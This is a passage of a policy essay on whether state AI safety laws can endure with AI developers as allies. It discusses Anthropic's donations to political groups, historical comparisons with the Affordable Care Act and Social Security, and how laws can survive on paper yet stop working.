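In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit affiliated with the super PACs, and in July it gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the February gift as support for a group that backs congressional candidates. Both descriptions could be fair, because a restricted gift can pay for a group's research and advertising about policy, which frees other donors' money for elections.

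Public First Action doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, so about three quarters of the money had come from elsewhere. The second gift would have raised Anthropic's share to just under 40%, or less if others had kept giving. That is enough for critics to call it Anthropic's group, but because most of the money would still have come from others, the group could probably survive on a much smaller budget if Anthropic changed its mind.

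### Unreliable friends and useful enemies

Industry support for a frontier safety law could shrink quickly because the law might have only three companies defending it, whereas Social Security has millions of defenders who make up their minds separately. If one of the companies decided that the rules had become a burden, the law would lose a third of its industry support, and the company's change of position would make news.

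The leading developers also change quickly. A developer that values a rule for its effect on rivals will value it less once those rivals have overtaken it. The new leader might have fought the rules while it was catching up, or it might have built its testing around them and see them as normal. Airlines that grew under deregulation had an obvious reason to support it, because it had let them into the market, but AI rules don't offer newcomers a comparable benefit.

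Companies also need other things from the government. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reported in October that Brown had given $250,000 to a Republican super PAC while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. Brown had made few political donations before, none to Republican candidates. The gift was personal and much smaller than Anthropic's $40 million, and having allies in both parties might even help the rules last. But General Motors changed sides on California's vehicle rules as administrations changed, and an AI developer could do the same.

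Anthropic has more reason than most to be careful about opposing the administration. The administration lifted its export controls on the Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a video summary accompanying *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The dispute was apparently about the models, not Anthropic's politics. Even so, a company that has just had its main products restricted may hesitate to fight the same officials over a state reporting law.

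People hostile to the company can become hostile to the rules it supports. Patashnik observes that Republicans find it difficult to keep supporting a policy after it becomes known as a Democratic one. An audit requirement known as Anthropic's could lose support in the same way, since opponents can attack the company's motives and ignore what the audit does. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was an attack of this kind. It is unclear whether Anthropic's support has lost the rules any votes, but approval from both Anthropic and OpenAI didn't save the federal testing order in May.

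### Should supporters of the rules accept such allies?

Supporters of the rules can't be very choosy about their allies. Nobody can point to a catastrophe that an incident report prevented, so the people who benefit from the rules will never organise to defend them as pensioners organise to defend their pensions. A small network of researchers, advocates and legislators did much to win these laws. Without the developers, that network would have to defend them against opponents who can write cheques for $25 million.

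The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, shows how allies in a regulated industry can help a law last. Insurers and hospitals preferred the new system to the old one, and hospitals pressed some Republican governors to accept an expansion of public insurance that they had first refused. The law survived ten years of attacks but lost several of its main cost controls, including a tax on expensive health plans and a board that could cut Medicare spending. Industry groups had made weakening that board a priority. The industry helped save the parts of the law that brought it customers, but had no reason to save those that would have reduced its income.

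Support from AI developers can also reduce public trust in the rules. Voters who dislike AI companies may assume that a law is weak, or a trick, if one of those companies pays to promote it. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe an existing debate among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their models or to keep the developers considered most responsible in the lead. Advocates who want developers to stop will not be eager to campaign alongside one.

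A simple sum helps to judge the bargain:

expected effect = chance that the rule survives × effect if it survives

Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of lasting ten years without the developers' support, and would achieve 80% of what legislators intended if it lasted. Its expected effect is 40%. With the developers' support, its chance of lasting rises to 80%, so weakening the rule to win that support is worthwhile as long as the weaker version would achieve more than half of what legislators intended. If the developers insist on a version that would achieve only 40%, the expected effect falls to 32%, and the rule's supporters would do better to refuse.

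The sum leaves out the chance of repairing a weak law later. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but wasn't due to pay regular retirement benefits until 1942, so it had few supporters. In 1939 Congress brought the payments forward and added benefits for widows and other survivors, which helped make it one of the country's most popular programmes. Legislators could expand a weak reporting law in the same way after a serious AI incident. They could also cite the existing law as an excuse not to act.

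On balance, it makes sense for the rules' supporters to accept developers' help against repeal, but not to let them decide what the rules contain. Help against repeal carries less of that risk because the text is already written. The risk is greater when Congress is drafting a replacement for the state laws and needs the companies' approval to pass it.

### A rule on the books and a rule that works

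Patashnik calls it "smothering" when a reform stays on the books but later policies destroy its spirit. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, and later Congresses added new ones without repealing the Act. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the Act passed, pushed for some of the new breaks.

AI rules could decay in the same way, because most of them depend on how seriously developers and regulators take them.

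| Part of the rules | It has survived on paper if | It still works if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developers publish one every year | Developers sometimes delay or change a model because of it |
| Incident reports | Developers file them on time | Regulators learn of serious incidents they would have missed, and follow them up |
| Illinois audit | An auditor signs a report | Auditors find faults and developers fix them |
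| New York's AI office | It has a director and a website | It can question a developer's tests and has used its power to consider further reporting requirements |
| Computing threshold | It remains at 10²⁶ operations | It still covers the models that could do the most harm |

Developers' reasons for supporting a rule affect how much they care whether it is enforced. A company that wants legal cover, or a federal law that keeps states from regulating, can be satisfied with a rule that regulators barely enforce. A company that sells to cautious customers needs a bit more enforcement, since an audit that never finds anything will eventually stop impressing those customers.

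A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs has the best commercial reason to keep the rule working. It gains nothing if a rival can publish an empty framework without penalty, so it should want regulators to read the rival's framework closely. This motive could lead a developer to report competitors that neglect the rule, which few outsiders know enough to do, though it is also the motive that critics of regulatory capture distrust most. The company would still prefer lenient treatment for itself, so regulators would have to enforce the rule equally.

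Developers will have chances to show that they want the RAISE Act to work, for example by arguing for a bigger AI office in New York even though they would help pay for it and face more questions. A developer that praised the act in public while disputing every fee would be supporting the law but not its enforcement.
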